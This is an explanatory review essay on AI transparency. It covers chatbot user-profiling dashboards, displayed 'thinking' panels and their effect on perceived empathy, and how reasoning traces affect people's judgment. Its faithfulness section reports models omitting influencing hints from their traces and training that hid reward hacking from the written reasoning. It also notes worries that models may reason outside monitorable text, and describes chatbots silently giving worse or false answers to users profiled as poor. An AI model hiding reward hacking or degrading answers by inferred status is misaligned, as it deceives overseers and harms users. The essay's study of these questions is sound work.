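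Readings for men improved steadily over the conversation, while those for women barely improved. Six women had conversations of more than four turns, and the panel misclassified three of them as men. One had asked for camping ideas, and another had told the chatbot that she didn't own any dresses. The panel also labelled both as having "some schooling", a category for people who had not reached high school. It switched the third woman's label to male after she mentioned that she enjoyed outdoor activities. With so few people, the difference between men and women could be due to chance, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, but the mistakes follow familiar stereotypes.

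When the panel mislabelled a user, the chatbot's behaviour often matched the wrong label. One man, who had never stated his gender, saw that the panel had him down as a woman, and the chatbot kept suggesting dresses. Chen and colleagues saw several such matches. The probes learned from conversations that language models had written to order, which could explain some wrong labels. In this case, though, the panel apparently identified the assumption behind the chatbot's advice, which is more useful in a dashboard than being right about the man himself. A score that compares the panel only with users' true attributes would count this case as a failure.

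### A shorter holiday and a better answer

The same man asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives. When he shifted the chatbot's assumption about his socioeconomic status towards "low" and had it write the plan again, the new itinerary lasted eight days.

His request for ten days was still in the conversation. A travel agent who thought a client was short of money might suggest a cheaper hotel or ask about the budget, but would be unlikely to drop two days without mentioning it. A user who saw only the eight-day plan might have taken the missing days for a careless mistake. Chen and colleagues had not expected this kind of bias. They found a worse case in their own tests, when they asked about getting to Hawaii. The chatbot first offered direct and connecting flights, but after they set the user's status to "low" it said there were no direct flights.

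These examples show that the direction labelled "low" can change an answer in ways that hurt the user, but not how often this happens to poorer users in ordinary conversations. Pinning forces the reading to an extreme, at a strength the researchers chose because it worked, and an ordinary conversation may shift the activations much less. The Maldives example is also a single rewritten answer.

One woman pinned her gender to "male" and found that the answers got better. She said it had felt as if "an extra filter" might be keeping information from her, and she was sad that the best settings didn't match who she was. Three other participants noticed more detailed answers when the profile was male, and one of them wanted to know why the chatbot had not recommended hiking when her profile was female. Another participant found the answers much shorter after a change in education or status. These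 are participants' impressions, not measurements, but nearly half the group identified some kind of biased response.

### Display, profiling or error

The unease could have come from seeing the profile on a screen, from learning that the chatbot was profiling people at all, or from its mistakes. The study wasn't designed to separate these causes, since every participant learned about the profiling by looking at the panel. The remaining evidence comes from the interviews and a few accounts from outside the study.

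Mistakes clearly caused some of the discomfort. The woman who got better answers as a man also said she had been "a little offended" by not being understood, and the six who said the profile can be uncomfortable thought it was especially so when it was wrong. But another participant found an "uncomfortable element" in the thought of an AI analysing who they were "behind the screen". Greater accuracy wouldn't remove that discomfort, and could easily make it worse.

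A newspaper columnist had a similar reaction to correct guesses. In The Indian Express' *Four prompts that can tell you what chatbots really know about you*, the columnist asked Gemini and ChatGPT to list what they had inferred from past conversations. They correctly inferred an income level, partly from questions about repairing a German car, and a long-term foot problem, from occasional questions about toe pain. The columnist was "perturbed", although each fact was fairly innocuous on its own. This is only one person's reaction, and the list was itself a kind of display, but the columnist reacted this way without seeing an error or a moving gauge.

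The display itself probably adds to the unease. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, tried the dashboard and remarked on "how weird it is to see the dials turn", in a post reproduced in Slashdot's *People Should Know About the 'Beliefs' LLMs Form About Them While Conversing*. When he asked for a baby-shower gift, the panel showed a young, middle-class woman. After he said the party was on Manhattan's Upper East Side, the panel changed the user to upper-class and the chatbot's suggestions included Gucci Baby. When he mentioned taking the subway from a factory job in Queens, the panel switched to a working-class man and the chatbot suggested a practical baby blanket. Zittrain was playing a part, so the panel revealed nothing about him. The weirdness seems to have come from watching the chatbot's assumptions about the user change as he added details.

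Not everyone finds this strange. One Slashdot commenter replied that a human could make the same deductions. Six TalkTuner participants drew a similar comparison, and one of them found it "very reassuring" that chatbots, like people, start with assumptions about the person they are talking to. This fits poorly with the theory that machines disturb us by taking over abilities we think of as human, since the resemblance comforted this participant.

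Profiling seems to be the most important source of the unease. The woman who felt offended and then sad still said that if the profile was always there, she would rather see and adjust it than have it be invisible. Her complaint was mainly about what the panel revealed. Hiding the panel would have spared her feelings, but she would still have received the worse answers.

This matters more now than in 2024 because later chatbots can infer much more than Llama-2-Chat-13B, a small model by today's standards. For The Straits Times' *AI chatbots know more about you than you realise* (2026), journalists invented a man called Marcus and gave Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini only questions he might ask. The chatbots correctly identified many of his attributes, including his age, job and emotional state. The journalists wrote the questions with Marcus in mind, so his attributes may have been easier to infer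 than a real person's. Better models should reduce users' unease if mistakes were its main cause, but if the main cause is profiling, a modern version of TalkTuner could be more accurate and more disturbing.

### What correcting the profile can fix

Participants particularly valued the controls when the profile was wrong. Five said, without prompting, that they preferred clicking a button to repeatedly typing out their details. Chen and colleagues report that the controls increased trust because people could correct the profile and get more suitable answers.

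It is harder to tell how much the controls reduced unease, because participants filled in questionnaires after using the plain chatbot and after using the panel with controls, but not after using the panel alone. The ratings can't separate the benefit of seeing the profile from the benefit of changing it. The psychologists who studied thought-detecting robots suspected that such machines disturb people by taking away control. The TalkTuner study could have tested that idea fairly directly by adding a questionnaire after participants used the panel alone, ideally with a question about discomfort.

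Correction also works best when the only problem is a wrong label. The man who kept getting dresses could pin "male" and would have been happy with stereotypical menswear. But the woman who got better answers as a man had to choose between an accurate profile and the answers she wanted. A user on a low income would face the same choice and also have to click on a label that many people find humiliating.

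Designers could let people switch off the effect of the profile. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) traces how cues such as a mention of Kwanzaa, an African American celebration, shift a model's recommendations. Suppressing the corresponding activity in selected layers worked at least as well as telling the model to ignore demographics, which occasionally increased stereotyping. For the woman with the filtered answers, such a switch would make more sense than pretending to be a man, but it would be less useful to the man who wanted menswear.

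Another approach is to ask people what they want instead of who they are. *Steerable Chatbots* (2025) tested interfaces that adjust a model's activations to suit preferences such as cost and ambiance, including one with a slider. Someone planning a cheap holiday could set a preference for low cost without declaring a social class, which would probably be less embarrassing.

These controls don't determine who else can use the profile. Chen and colleagues point out that pinning keeps personal details out of the chat history, which is better for privacy than typing them in. But a company that recorded the pins would have a profile that its customers had checked. Zittrain, whom Weaver quotes, imagines a car dealership's chatbot that has worked out how much a buyer is willing to spend. The buyer would want to see that estimate, but correcting it would mostly help the dealer.

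### After the prototype

Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) restated the case for dashboards and presented TalkTuner at a workshop at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center the same year. Attendees worried that some probes reflect stereotypes more than insight, and that a simple interface can obscure a complicated system. They recommended testing with real conversations and giving users access to the traits that systems infer about them. Weaver's December 2025 article lists race among the attributes on the panel, which the 2024 version did not include, but it describes the same user study of nineteen participants. The Harvard group does not appear to have published a larger study.

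Huang and colleagues propose a successor called Latent Mirror, which would let people inspect and change a profile built up over months or years. Users could suppress an inference and compare the answers before and after, as the man with the Maldives itinerary did. The profile would cover goals and emotional cues as well as demographics, so any discomfort about profiling could be much greater than with TalkTuner's four broad categories.

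The closest everyday equivalent is the memory feature in chatbots such as ChatGPT, which saves short notes about users and lets them review, change or delete them. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 of these notes from donated ChatGPT histories. Only 4 per cent came after a user asked ChatGPT to remember or forget something. About half contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure in career decisions. Of the 65 people with saved notes, 35 per cent had notes containing health information, even though OpenAI's policy is not to store such details unless the user asks.

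Dash and colleagues did not study how people felt when they read the system's notes about them, so this much larger group can't confirm what the nineteen TalkTuner users reported. The notes are also sentences the system wrote, not readings of its activations. If the runner found "is an older adult" among them, she could delete it, but the model might infer it again from her next question about her knee.

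## Visible "thinking" and the impression of a caring chatbot

TalkTuner took its readings from a model's activations. It is much easier to have a chatbot describe its own intentions in a sentence or two, such as being supportive and not judging the user, and many commercial chatbots display text like this. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) tested how such sentences affect people who ask for help with a personal problem. They treat visible thinking as self-presentation, an idea from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared people in company to actors adjusting a performance to their audience. On this view, the text shapes what people think of the chatbot but doesn't tell them how it produced its answer.

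### Thinking written to order

The 234 participants lived in the United States and were 45 years old on average. Each wrote two messages to a chatbot, one about a habit they wanted to improve and one about a recent situation that had caused a difficult feeling, such as guilt or stress. The chatbot answered each message with one short piece of advice. For 77 people, the advice appeared without any "thinking". The others first saw an animated panel of "thinking" for five seconds. In the emotional version (77 people), the text was about empathy, validation and not judging. In the expertise version (80 people), it was about reliable knowledge and left feelings out.

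One participant in the emotional group felt overwhelmed by too many tasks at once. According to the panel, the chatbot aimed to provide a safe and supportive environment that would validate the user's feelings. The chatbot then advised the participant to break the work into smaller tasks, keep a priority list and take breaks.

GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, wrote both the panel text and the advice. For the panel, Cox and colleagues asked it to state the chatbot's values and intentions without giving the exact reply. They generated the advice with a separate prompt, which was the same for all three groups. The panel therefore exposed no internal state. It also wasn't a reasoning trace in the usual sense, because the model did not use it to work towards an answer. When a panel shows a model's real internal state, it is hard to separate the effect of the information from the effect of presenting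 it as a glimpse inside the machine. This panel contained no such information, so any effect it had on people came from its presentation.

The set-up has parallels in commercial products. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who use commercial reasoning models often don't see the full trace. They may see a summary by a smaller model, or only a label such as "reflecting" or "planning".

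### What the panel changed

Participants rated the chatbot's empathy by responding to ten statements, such as "The chatbot showed interest in me", on a slider from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). Six measured emotional responsiveness, and four measured understanding and trust. The other ratings used a scale from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | Emotional thinking | Expertise thinking | No thinking |
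|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived empathy, overall (0–100) | 55.6 | 52.2 | 45.8 |
| Emotional responsiveness (0–100) | 49.1 | 39.2 | 35.2 |
| Understanding and trust (0–100) | 65.4 | 71.6 | 61.7 |
| Warmth (1–7) | 4.71 | 4.22 | 4.01 |
| Competence (1–7) | 5.29 | 5.58 | 5.19 |
| Respect (1–7) | 5.51 | 5.49 | 5.26 |
| Wish to continue (1–7) | 4.36 | 4.24 | 3.79 |

Compared with showing no thinking, the emotional version significantly raised perceived empathy, emotional responsiveness and warmth, while the expertise version significantly raised only understanding and trust. Competence, respect and the wish to talk to the chatbot again did not differ significantly between groups. It's a little surprising that the expertise version did not make the chatbot seem more competent, though participants could also judge the advice itself.

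The significant differences from the group shown no thinking were modest, with a Cohen's d of roughly 0.4 to 0.5. The average score for emotional responsiveness was 49.1, almost exactly the middle of the slider, so the emotional panel moved people from mild disagreement to neutrality. But individual ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 30 points, and the written comments may explain why.

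### A friend to some and a fake to others

Several people who saw the emotional version compared the chatbot to a friend, or called it "real" or "human". One wrote that when it paused to think, it seemed to be considering their situation carefully. Others described it as "weird", "patronizing" or "inauthentic". One thought the chatbot was trying to sympathise but that it felt fake, and another just wanted a direct response, "not a pop psych opinion". According to Cox and colleagues, people who objected to a chatbot expressing emotions tended to regard chatbots as tools.

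The same prompt produced the advice in every group, but people described the chatbot differently. The expertise version reminded people of a search engine or a textbook, and some meant this as praise. One participant, who reported having enough emotional trauma already, found the advice more credible because it came without flattery. Others called this chatbot cold, and one felt silly for having shared a problem with it. People who saw no thinking complained of boredom and stock answers, and one wrote that the chatbot had shown no interest in them.

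Cox and colleagues don't say how many people made each kind of comment. They also asked those who saw a panel how they had felt while the chatbot was "thinking", which invites people to describe a reaction they might not otherwise have noticed. Participants did not rate eeriness or discomfort. "Weird" was the closest any comment came to the unease psychologists predicted for machines that seem to feel, and on average people found the emotional version warmer.

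### Warm thinking before plain advice

Some participants were disappointed by the advice because the thinking shown in the panel had raised their expectations. One person in the emotional group liked the basic answer but had expected something deeper, since the thinking had suggested a more empathetic and personal reply. Someone in the expertise group had expected a strategic, personalised response and got what seemed a minimal one. The thinking made the disappointment worse because the effort it showed didn't match the result.

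Cox and colleagues call this a negative expectancy violation, meaning the chatbot fell short of an expectation its own display had raised. Suppose the reasoning trace shown to the runner had been about acknowledging how much Sunday's race meant to her, but the reply had only told her to rest the knee. She might have thought the reply a bit brief if she hadn't seen the trace, but having seen it, she could reasonably feel that the chatbot had broken a promise.

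A few people had the opposite complaint, that the emotional support was excessive for a problem with a habit. The ratings don't clearly support this. In all three groups, conversations about feelings scored higher on empathy and warmth than conversations about habits, but the panel's effect did not depend significantly on the topic.

The disappointment arose partly because the experiment deliberately followed warm thinking with neutral advice. A chatbot that writes its trace and its reply in one go should be more consistent. However, if a company has a second model summarise the trace, the summary could easily be warmer than the answer.

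### How much the wait explains

The group that saw no thinking also didn't have to wait the extra five seconds, so a blank pause might have produced some of the same effects. Some participants in the other groups credited the pause itself, including one who trusted that the chatbot was taking its time to answer seriously, though another was irritated that it took so long.

Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, tested pauses without any thinking text. They gave 240 people writing and advice tasks with an AI assistant that took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to begin each answer. Ratings of its thoughtfulness averaged 5.76 out of 7 after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 and 6.11 after 20. The difference between 2 and 9 seconds was about 0.3 standard deviations, not much smaller than the effects in Cox's panel. Of the 140 people who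 noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. But the wait had no significant effect on trust, and Tan and colleagues did not measure warmth or empathy.

Having something to watch may matter more than the length of the wait. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. When a model had answered the same opening question before, the site chose at random whether to generate a new answer, which unfolded on the screen, or to show the stored one at once. The same text won 57 per cent of its decisive votes when people watched it unfold and 29 per cent when it appeared all at once. Voters also called the instant version superficial more often, much as Cox's participants who saw no thinking complained about stock answers. Among answers that unfolded, slower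 ones had no detectable advantage. People may have preferred watching answers unfold because of the "labour illusion", the tendency to value a service more when its work is visible, and an animated panel labelled as thinking looks a lot like visible work.

*Explaining the Wait* (Zhang, Tsiakas and Schneegass, 2024) tested a chatbot with 194 people. It replied either instantly or after a delay that depended on the length of the answer, and some participants also saw a short text justifying the response time. The text made the chatbot seem more transparent and trustworthy when it replied instantly, but had no effect when the reply was delayed. In *Designing for explanation-driven trust in Chatbots*, a Delft thesis that describes an experiment with the same design, delay alone did not significantly affect trust or the sense of social presence.

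In Cox's study, both kinds of thinking stayed on screen for five seconds, so waiting can't explain the differences between them. Emotional responsiveness was 10 points higher with emotional thinking than with expertise thinking, a difference that only just reached significance, and 4 points higher with expertise thinking than with none. Most of the gain from emotional thinking over no thinking therefore seems to come from the caring words.

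However, the overall empathy score, which also includes understanding and trust, rose with both kinds of thinking. It rose by 10 points with emotional thinking and by 6 points with expertise thinking, even though Cox and colleagues had told the model to leave empathy and reassurance out of the latter. The 6-point rise was not statistically significant, and the talk of expertise may have caused some of it. Still, up to about two-thirds of the 10-point gain might have come from the pause, the animation or the sight of any thinking at all. A fourth group that watched five seconds of animation without words would have helped to test this.

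### Six words of inner thought

An earlier experiment had a much shorter delay. In *Using a Secondary Channel to Display the Internal Empathic Resonance*, Schmidmaier, Rupp and Mayer (2025) asked 188 people to talk to a chatbot called ELLMO about a difficult situation with another person. Before each reply, the model wrote an "inner thought" of at most six words, such as "That makes me feel frustrated". It did this for everyone, but only half the participants saw the thoughts appear, letter by letter, near the box where they typed. This added about a second before the reply.

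The median empathy rating was 74.0 among people who saw the thoughts and 64.5 among those who didn't, on the same 100-point scale that Cox used. Schmidmaier and colleagues describe the effect as small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who saw the thoughts would give the higher rating about 60 per cent of the time. Seeing the thoughts did not significantly change how much people wrote or how long they stayed.

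This is in some ways a cleaner test than Cox's. In both groups, the model wrote each thought and reply together, with the thought first, so the thought could influence the reply and only the display differed. One second is also a short time to create an impression of deliberation, although the moving letters may have looked like work. The replies were meant to mirror and validate people's feelings, so the display did not raise hopes of empathy that the chatbot then failed to meet. Participants also had a real conversation, typically of about ten messages, whereas Cox's participants sent only one message on each topic.

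Schmidmaier and colleagues warn that such displays could lead people to overestimate a system's emotional intelligence. They recommend presenting the thoughts as a design feature and avoiding language that claims actual emotional states. Yet in their own prompt, they instructed the chatbot to use first-person phrases such as "I feel" and gave "That makes me sad" as a sample answer. More careful wording might work just as well, but they tested only one style.

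### Robots that talk to themselves

Before chatbots displayed their thinking, researchers in Palermo had tried something similar with robots. *Automation Inner Speech as an Anthropomorphic Feature Affecting Human Trust* (Geraci, D'Amico and colleagues, 2021) proposed that people might trust a robot more if it spoke its inner speech aloud, because this would make the robot more transparent and more humanlike.

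To test the idea, the group had people and a robot set a virtual table together on a tablet. If a participant asked the robot to put the knife on the wrong side of the plate, it asked itself aloud whether the person didn't know the rule or was testing it. It then asked the participant whether they really wanted to break etiquette. If they insisted, it said to itself that it didn't want to disappoint them, and obeyed. A double voice effect and coloured lights distinguished these asides from ordinary speech. As in Cox's experiment, the "inner" speech was part of the presentation. The researchers had written the lines beforehand and tied each to an event on the tablet so that everyone would hear the same thing.

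The first results, reported by Pipitone, Geraci and colleagues (2021) in *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Trust and Anthropomorphic Cues in Human-Robot Cooperation*, showed that trust among 27 people rose from 65.7 to 68.9 out of 100 after they worked with the robot. Their ratings of its humanlike qualities also rose. The pandemic had delayed recruitment of a control group, so these increases could have come simply from meeting a robot.

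*Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Human Trust and Anthropomorphism* (Pipitone, Geraci and colleagues, 2023) compared 33 people who heard the inner speech of Pepper, a humanoid robot, with 18 who heard only its ordinary speech. None of them had met a robot in person before. Trust rose by about 9 points in both groups, so inner speech doesn't appear to explain the rise. Ratings of how humanlike Pepper was rose by 0.61 on a five-point scale with inner speech and 0.20 without it, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

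Inner speech made Pepper seem significantly more lively and more intelligent. But these are only two of the six measures, and the comparison is weak because many people in the control group dropped out after the first questionnaire. Perceived safety, the measure closest to unease, hardly changed in either group.

The contrast with the chatbots may be partly because people could also react to Pepper's face, arms and voice, so a few spoken thoughts may add less to their impression of it than they would to their impression of a text chatbot. Pepper's asides also mixed explanations of the etiquette rules with jokes and worries, and the experiment can't show which of these made it seem intelligent.

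### Seeming to care and having feelings

People can rate a chatbot as empathic without believing that it feels anything. In the interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), almost all participants described chatbot empathy as a programmed imitation. One said that an AI displays empathy without having it, and another said that a chatbot understands an experience only "on a theoretical level".

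At the end of the session, Cox and colleagues asked participants about their beliefs in chatbots' feelings and intelligence, and found no significant difference between the three groups. They used this to check that the groups were comparable, but because the questions came after the panel, the answers also weakly suggest that five seconds of caring text did not convince many people that chatbots have feelings. Schmidmaier and colleagues did not ask whether participants believed the inner thoughts were real internal states, so some may have believed they were seeing inside the system while others just liked the tone.

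Lack and colleagues argue that a displayed chain of thought encourages people to see the system as a thinker, but that they defer to it only if they also consider it more capable than themselves. Being able to think is not enough, since most people can think but are not qualified to advise on a drug dose. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but it fits the ratings in Cox's study, where expertise thinking significantly raised understanding and trust and emotional thinking did not. It also fits the earlier finding that people who credit a model with intelligence take its advice more often, while those who credit it with feelings take it less often. However, only one of the four statements behind Cox's understanding and trust score mentions trust. Participants did write about how willing they were to follow the advice, but Cox and colleagues did not check whether they followed it.

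## How reading a model's reasoning affects people's judgment

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) tested whether seeing a model's reasoning helps people with problems that have right answers. In their preregistered experiment, 559 people in the United States worked on ten logical reasoning problems in the style of the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. One problem quoted Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common and asked which of five statements was the closest parallel.

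### Ten logic problems and an AI to consult

Participants worked on problems beside a chat window and had to consult the AI at least once per problem. For 187 of them, the AI gave only its answer. Another 183 read a full reasoning trace and could then press a button to reveal the answer. The remaining 189 saw a short summary of the reasoning with the answer. Fernandes and colleagues chose problems on which the AI was right half the time, so anyone who copied every answer would have scored 5 out of 10. They didn't tell participants how often the AI was right.

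| Average result | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (out of 10) | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' own estimate (out of 10) | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Workload (0–100) | 43.85 | 45.19 | 45.58 |
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Appeal (−3 to +3) | 0.73 | 1.32 | 1.31 |

People who read full traces solved significantly fewer problems than those who saw summaries or only answers, while summaries made almost no difference. Yet both traces and summaries significantly raised trust and appeal, a rating of how interesting, exciting and novel the system seemed. The caring "thinking" text had similarly raised ratings of warmth and empathy. Reported workload did not differ significantly between the groups. On average, sessions lasted 8 minutes longer with full traces and 16 minutes longer with summaries than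 with answers alone, but people spent part of that time on extra questions about the reasoning.

Participants' descriptions of how they worked may explain the lower scores. About 35 per cent of those who saw full traces used the AI mainly as a source of answers, compared with 28 per cent of those who saw summaries. Fewer of them formed their own view before comparing it with the AI's (21 per cent against 29). One in ten found the trace a burden, and one participant asked the AI to "dumb it down".

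But the groups did not all use the same model. GPT-5 shows users only summaries of its reasoning, so Fernandes and colleagues took the full traces from gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model from OpenAI. The two models scored the same on the chosen problems, but the smaller model's reasoning may have been less clear, or its mistakes more convincing. People shown the full traces were also the only ones who had to press a button to see the answer. The experiment therefore can't show that the length of the traces hurt them. The comparison between summaries and answers alone is easier to interpret because GPT-5 produced both. People who saw summaries liked and trusted the system more than those who saw only answers, but they did no better on the problems.

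### Appeal, trust and overconfidence

Participants in every group thought they had solved about eight problems. Although Fernandes and colleagues had promised a small bonus for an accurate estimate, the estimates correlated only weakly with the scores, at about 0.1 or less. People who said they planned and checked their own thinking while using AI overestimated slightly more than others.

Participants also rated their confidence after each problem. The Brier score assesses these ratings by averaging the squared difference between a person's confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, and someone who always answered "50 per cent" would score 0.25. The average score was 0.289 with answers alone, 0.296 with summaries and 0.342 with full traces, so the typical participant would have done better by saying "50 per cent" every time.

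Fernandes and colleagues then asked why traces went with more overestimation. They used a mediation analysis, which splits the difference between two groups into the part that runs through some measured factor and the part that doesn't. They considered trust and appeal together. For the full trace, the calculation for appeal is:

effect through appeal = effect of the trace on appeal × link between appeal and overestimation = 0.45 × 0.15 ≈ 0.07

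The result is in standard deviations, and one standard deviation of overestimation was about two problems, so appeal accounts for roughly 0.14 of a problem. The same calculation for trust gives 0.26 × 0.09 ≈ 0.02 standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The study therefore found that traces led to overestimation through their appeal, not through trust. Fernandes and colleagues attribute this to fluency. People enjoy reading smooth, engaging reasoning and mistake that enjoyment for a sign that they have understood the problem themselves.

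The explanation is plausible, but I wouldn't rely on it much. The full-trace group overestimated by 0.70 of a problem more than the answer-only group, and appeal explains only about a fifth of that difference.

Trust and appeal were also closely correlated (0.65), and trust did mediate an effect when Fernandes and colleagues tested it without appeal. Participants gave both ratings after the problems, so those who believed they had done well may have enjoyed the system more.

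Participants who read full traces overestimated their performance more than those who saw only answers because they scored lower and didn't notice. The two groups' estimates were almost the same, at 7.91 with full traces and 7.92 with answers alone. If an appealing trace had made people think better of their own work, estimates should have been higher among those who read full traces.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

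A trace could still be useful if it helped people decide when to believe the AI. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges, which were too hard for most of them to check. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

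| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the trace accepted more right answers and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones, so their judgments were better overall (60.4 per cent correct, against 53.8 for people shown no explanation). These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. That conclusion fits the one-sided argument somewhat better, since a second model wrote it specifically to defend the answer. Showing arguments both for and against looks the most promising, but each percentage is based on about a hundred judgments,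 so differences of a few points could easily be chance.

This result seems to conflict with the lower scores in the LSAT experiment, but people in that experiment solved problems rather than judging finished answers. Palod and colleagues also used the same model's answers throughout, which makes it more likely that gpt-oss-20b, or the button, contributed to the lower LSAT scores.

A smaller study, *LLM4Trust* (2026), had results more favourable to explanations. Its 20 volunteers answered twelve questions about evaluating trust, and their accuracy rose by 29 per cent and their confidence by 25 per cent when they could read a model's step-by-step explanations. Explanations may well help when the model is usually right. The two larger experiments deliberately used models that were wrong half the time, which is a harder test and probably a higher error rate than most users encounter.

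### Which sentence made the difference?

People can also use a trace to work out how the model reached its answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested one part of this, whether readers can tell which earlier sentence influenced a later one.

The researchers took reasoning traces that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, had written for simple school maths problems. To find which earlier sentences actually influenced a later one, they deleted only one earlier sentence and had the model write the later sentence again. They used settings that remove randomness, so only the deletion could change the result. If the new sentence meant something different from the original, they counted the deleted sentence as an influence.

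Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions. Each question marked four earlier sentences, only one of which had influenced the target sentence, and showed how the target would begin if that sentence were removed. Participants averaged 29 per cent correct, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, and the best participant scored 48 per cent. Taking the most popular choice on each question raised accuracy only to 40 per cent. Having a scientific background, having experience with AI or spending longer on a question did not help.

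One question concerned James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence gave the length of each sprint. The sentence that influenced it was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model began to write about what it should find first. A reader would naturally choose the earlier sentence that restated the numbers in the problem, but deleting it made no difference, presumably because the model still had the problem to refer to.

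Readers clearly misjudged what would come next in the text, but it is less clear that they misunderstood how the model solved the problem. The test counted any change in a sentence's meaning, even if the final answer stayed the same, and a filler phrase can change the next sentence without affecting the arithmetic. Participants also scored much higher on DeepSeek-R1's traces (38 per cent) than on Qwen-3's (21 per cent, which is worse than guessing), so the results don't support a general claim that people can't follow AI reasoning. But a reader who feels that a trace makes perfect sense may still be wrong about which parts of it influenced what followed.

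### Faithfulness

A reasoning trace is faithful if it accurately reflects the computation that produced the answer. A trace can be true and sensible without being faithful. For example, if the chatbot told the runner to rest mainly because it inferred she was an older adult, but the trace discussed only her sore knee, the trace would be unfaithful even if every sentence in it were correct.

Researchers can't compare a trace with the whole computation, so they often check whether it mentions an influence they introduced themselves. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint evidently influenced it, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions the hint. In 2025, Anthropic found that reasoning models often left such hints out of their traces, which surprised many people who had assumed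 the text showed the model's actual reasoning.

A later study of open models, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of twelve models. The model acknowledged the hint only in its trace in 55.4 per cent of cases, only in its answer in 0.5 per cent, and in neither in 11.8 per cent. The trace therefore mentioned the hint in about 88 per cent of cases. Someone who read only the answers would have missed most of these influences.

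Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* safety report from October 2026, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which the training process acted directly on the reasoning. During training, the model's solutions showed 26 per cent more signs of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task properly. Over the same period, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less common in the reasoning, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

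The reasoning looked cleaner as the behaviour got worse, so a person who saw only the traces could have concluded that training was fixing the problem.

Training may produce a misleading trace even when developers don't target the reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a similar outcome from adding a KL penalty, which is commonly used in training to discourage a model from drifting too far from its earlier version. The model learned to hack the task while its trace described an honest attempt to solve it.

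Models may also write out less of their reasoning in future. A model with recurrent depth passes its activations through some of the same layers repeatedly before it writes the next token, so it can do more computation without writing more words. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays press reports that OpenAI's Astra model makes limited use of the technique. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, did not know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, but he feared what would happen if OpenAI took the technique further. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt worried that models might eventually reason almost entirely outside the text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that preserving written reasoning and using it for monitoring is a core goal of the company's research.

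Someone reading a "thinking" panel might not notice the change, because the panel could show the same fluent sentences as before even if less of the model's reasoning happened in them. Probes and other tools could still measure the model's activations, though researchers might have to adapt them.

### Whether to call it thinking

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop using "reasoning" or "thinking" for the text a model writes before its answer, and should use the neutral name "intermediate tokens". Their argument starts with how companies train reasoning models. The model writes some text and then an answer, a program checks the answer, and training makes sequences that end in correct answers more likely. Typically nothing checks the text before the answer, so it can become whatever helps the model reach the answer, whether or not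 a person could follow it.

In their most striking experiments, the group trained models on mazes together with the working of A*, a standard search algorithm whose steps a program can verify. The models sometimes found the right path even when their working was invalid. The group then trained other models on working swapped between mazes, so that the text described a different maze from the one being solved. These models did about as well as the first ones, and sometimes better. Accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped working, which suggests that the models needed a consistent pattern more than a meaningful one. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) concludes from such results that requiring the text to make sense is unnecessary for performance and potentially very misleading.

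The length of a model's reasoning is also a poor guide. A model trained on complicated mazes often wrote extremely long reasoning for an empty grid. An interface that reports how long a model "thought" encourages people to take that time as a sign of effort or care.

The maze experiments show that a trace can be useful to a model without being meaningful. The traces of a large commercial model may still be meaningful, since such a model learned from human writing and was not trained on deliberately scrambled traces. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that some passages may be interpretable, but argue that readers can't rely on this when deciding whether to trust an answer and should check the answer itself. They also cite the experiment by Palod and colleagues as evidence that traces make people more likely to accept wrong answers, but the experiment's figures don't support this.

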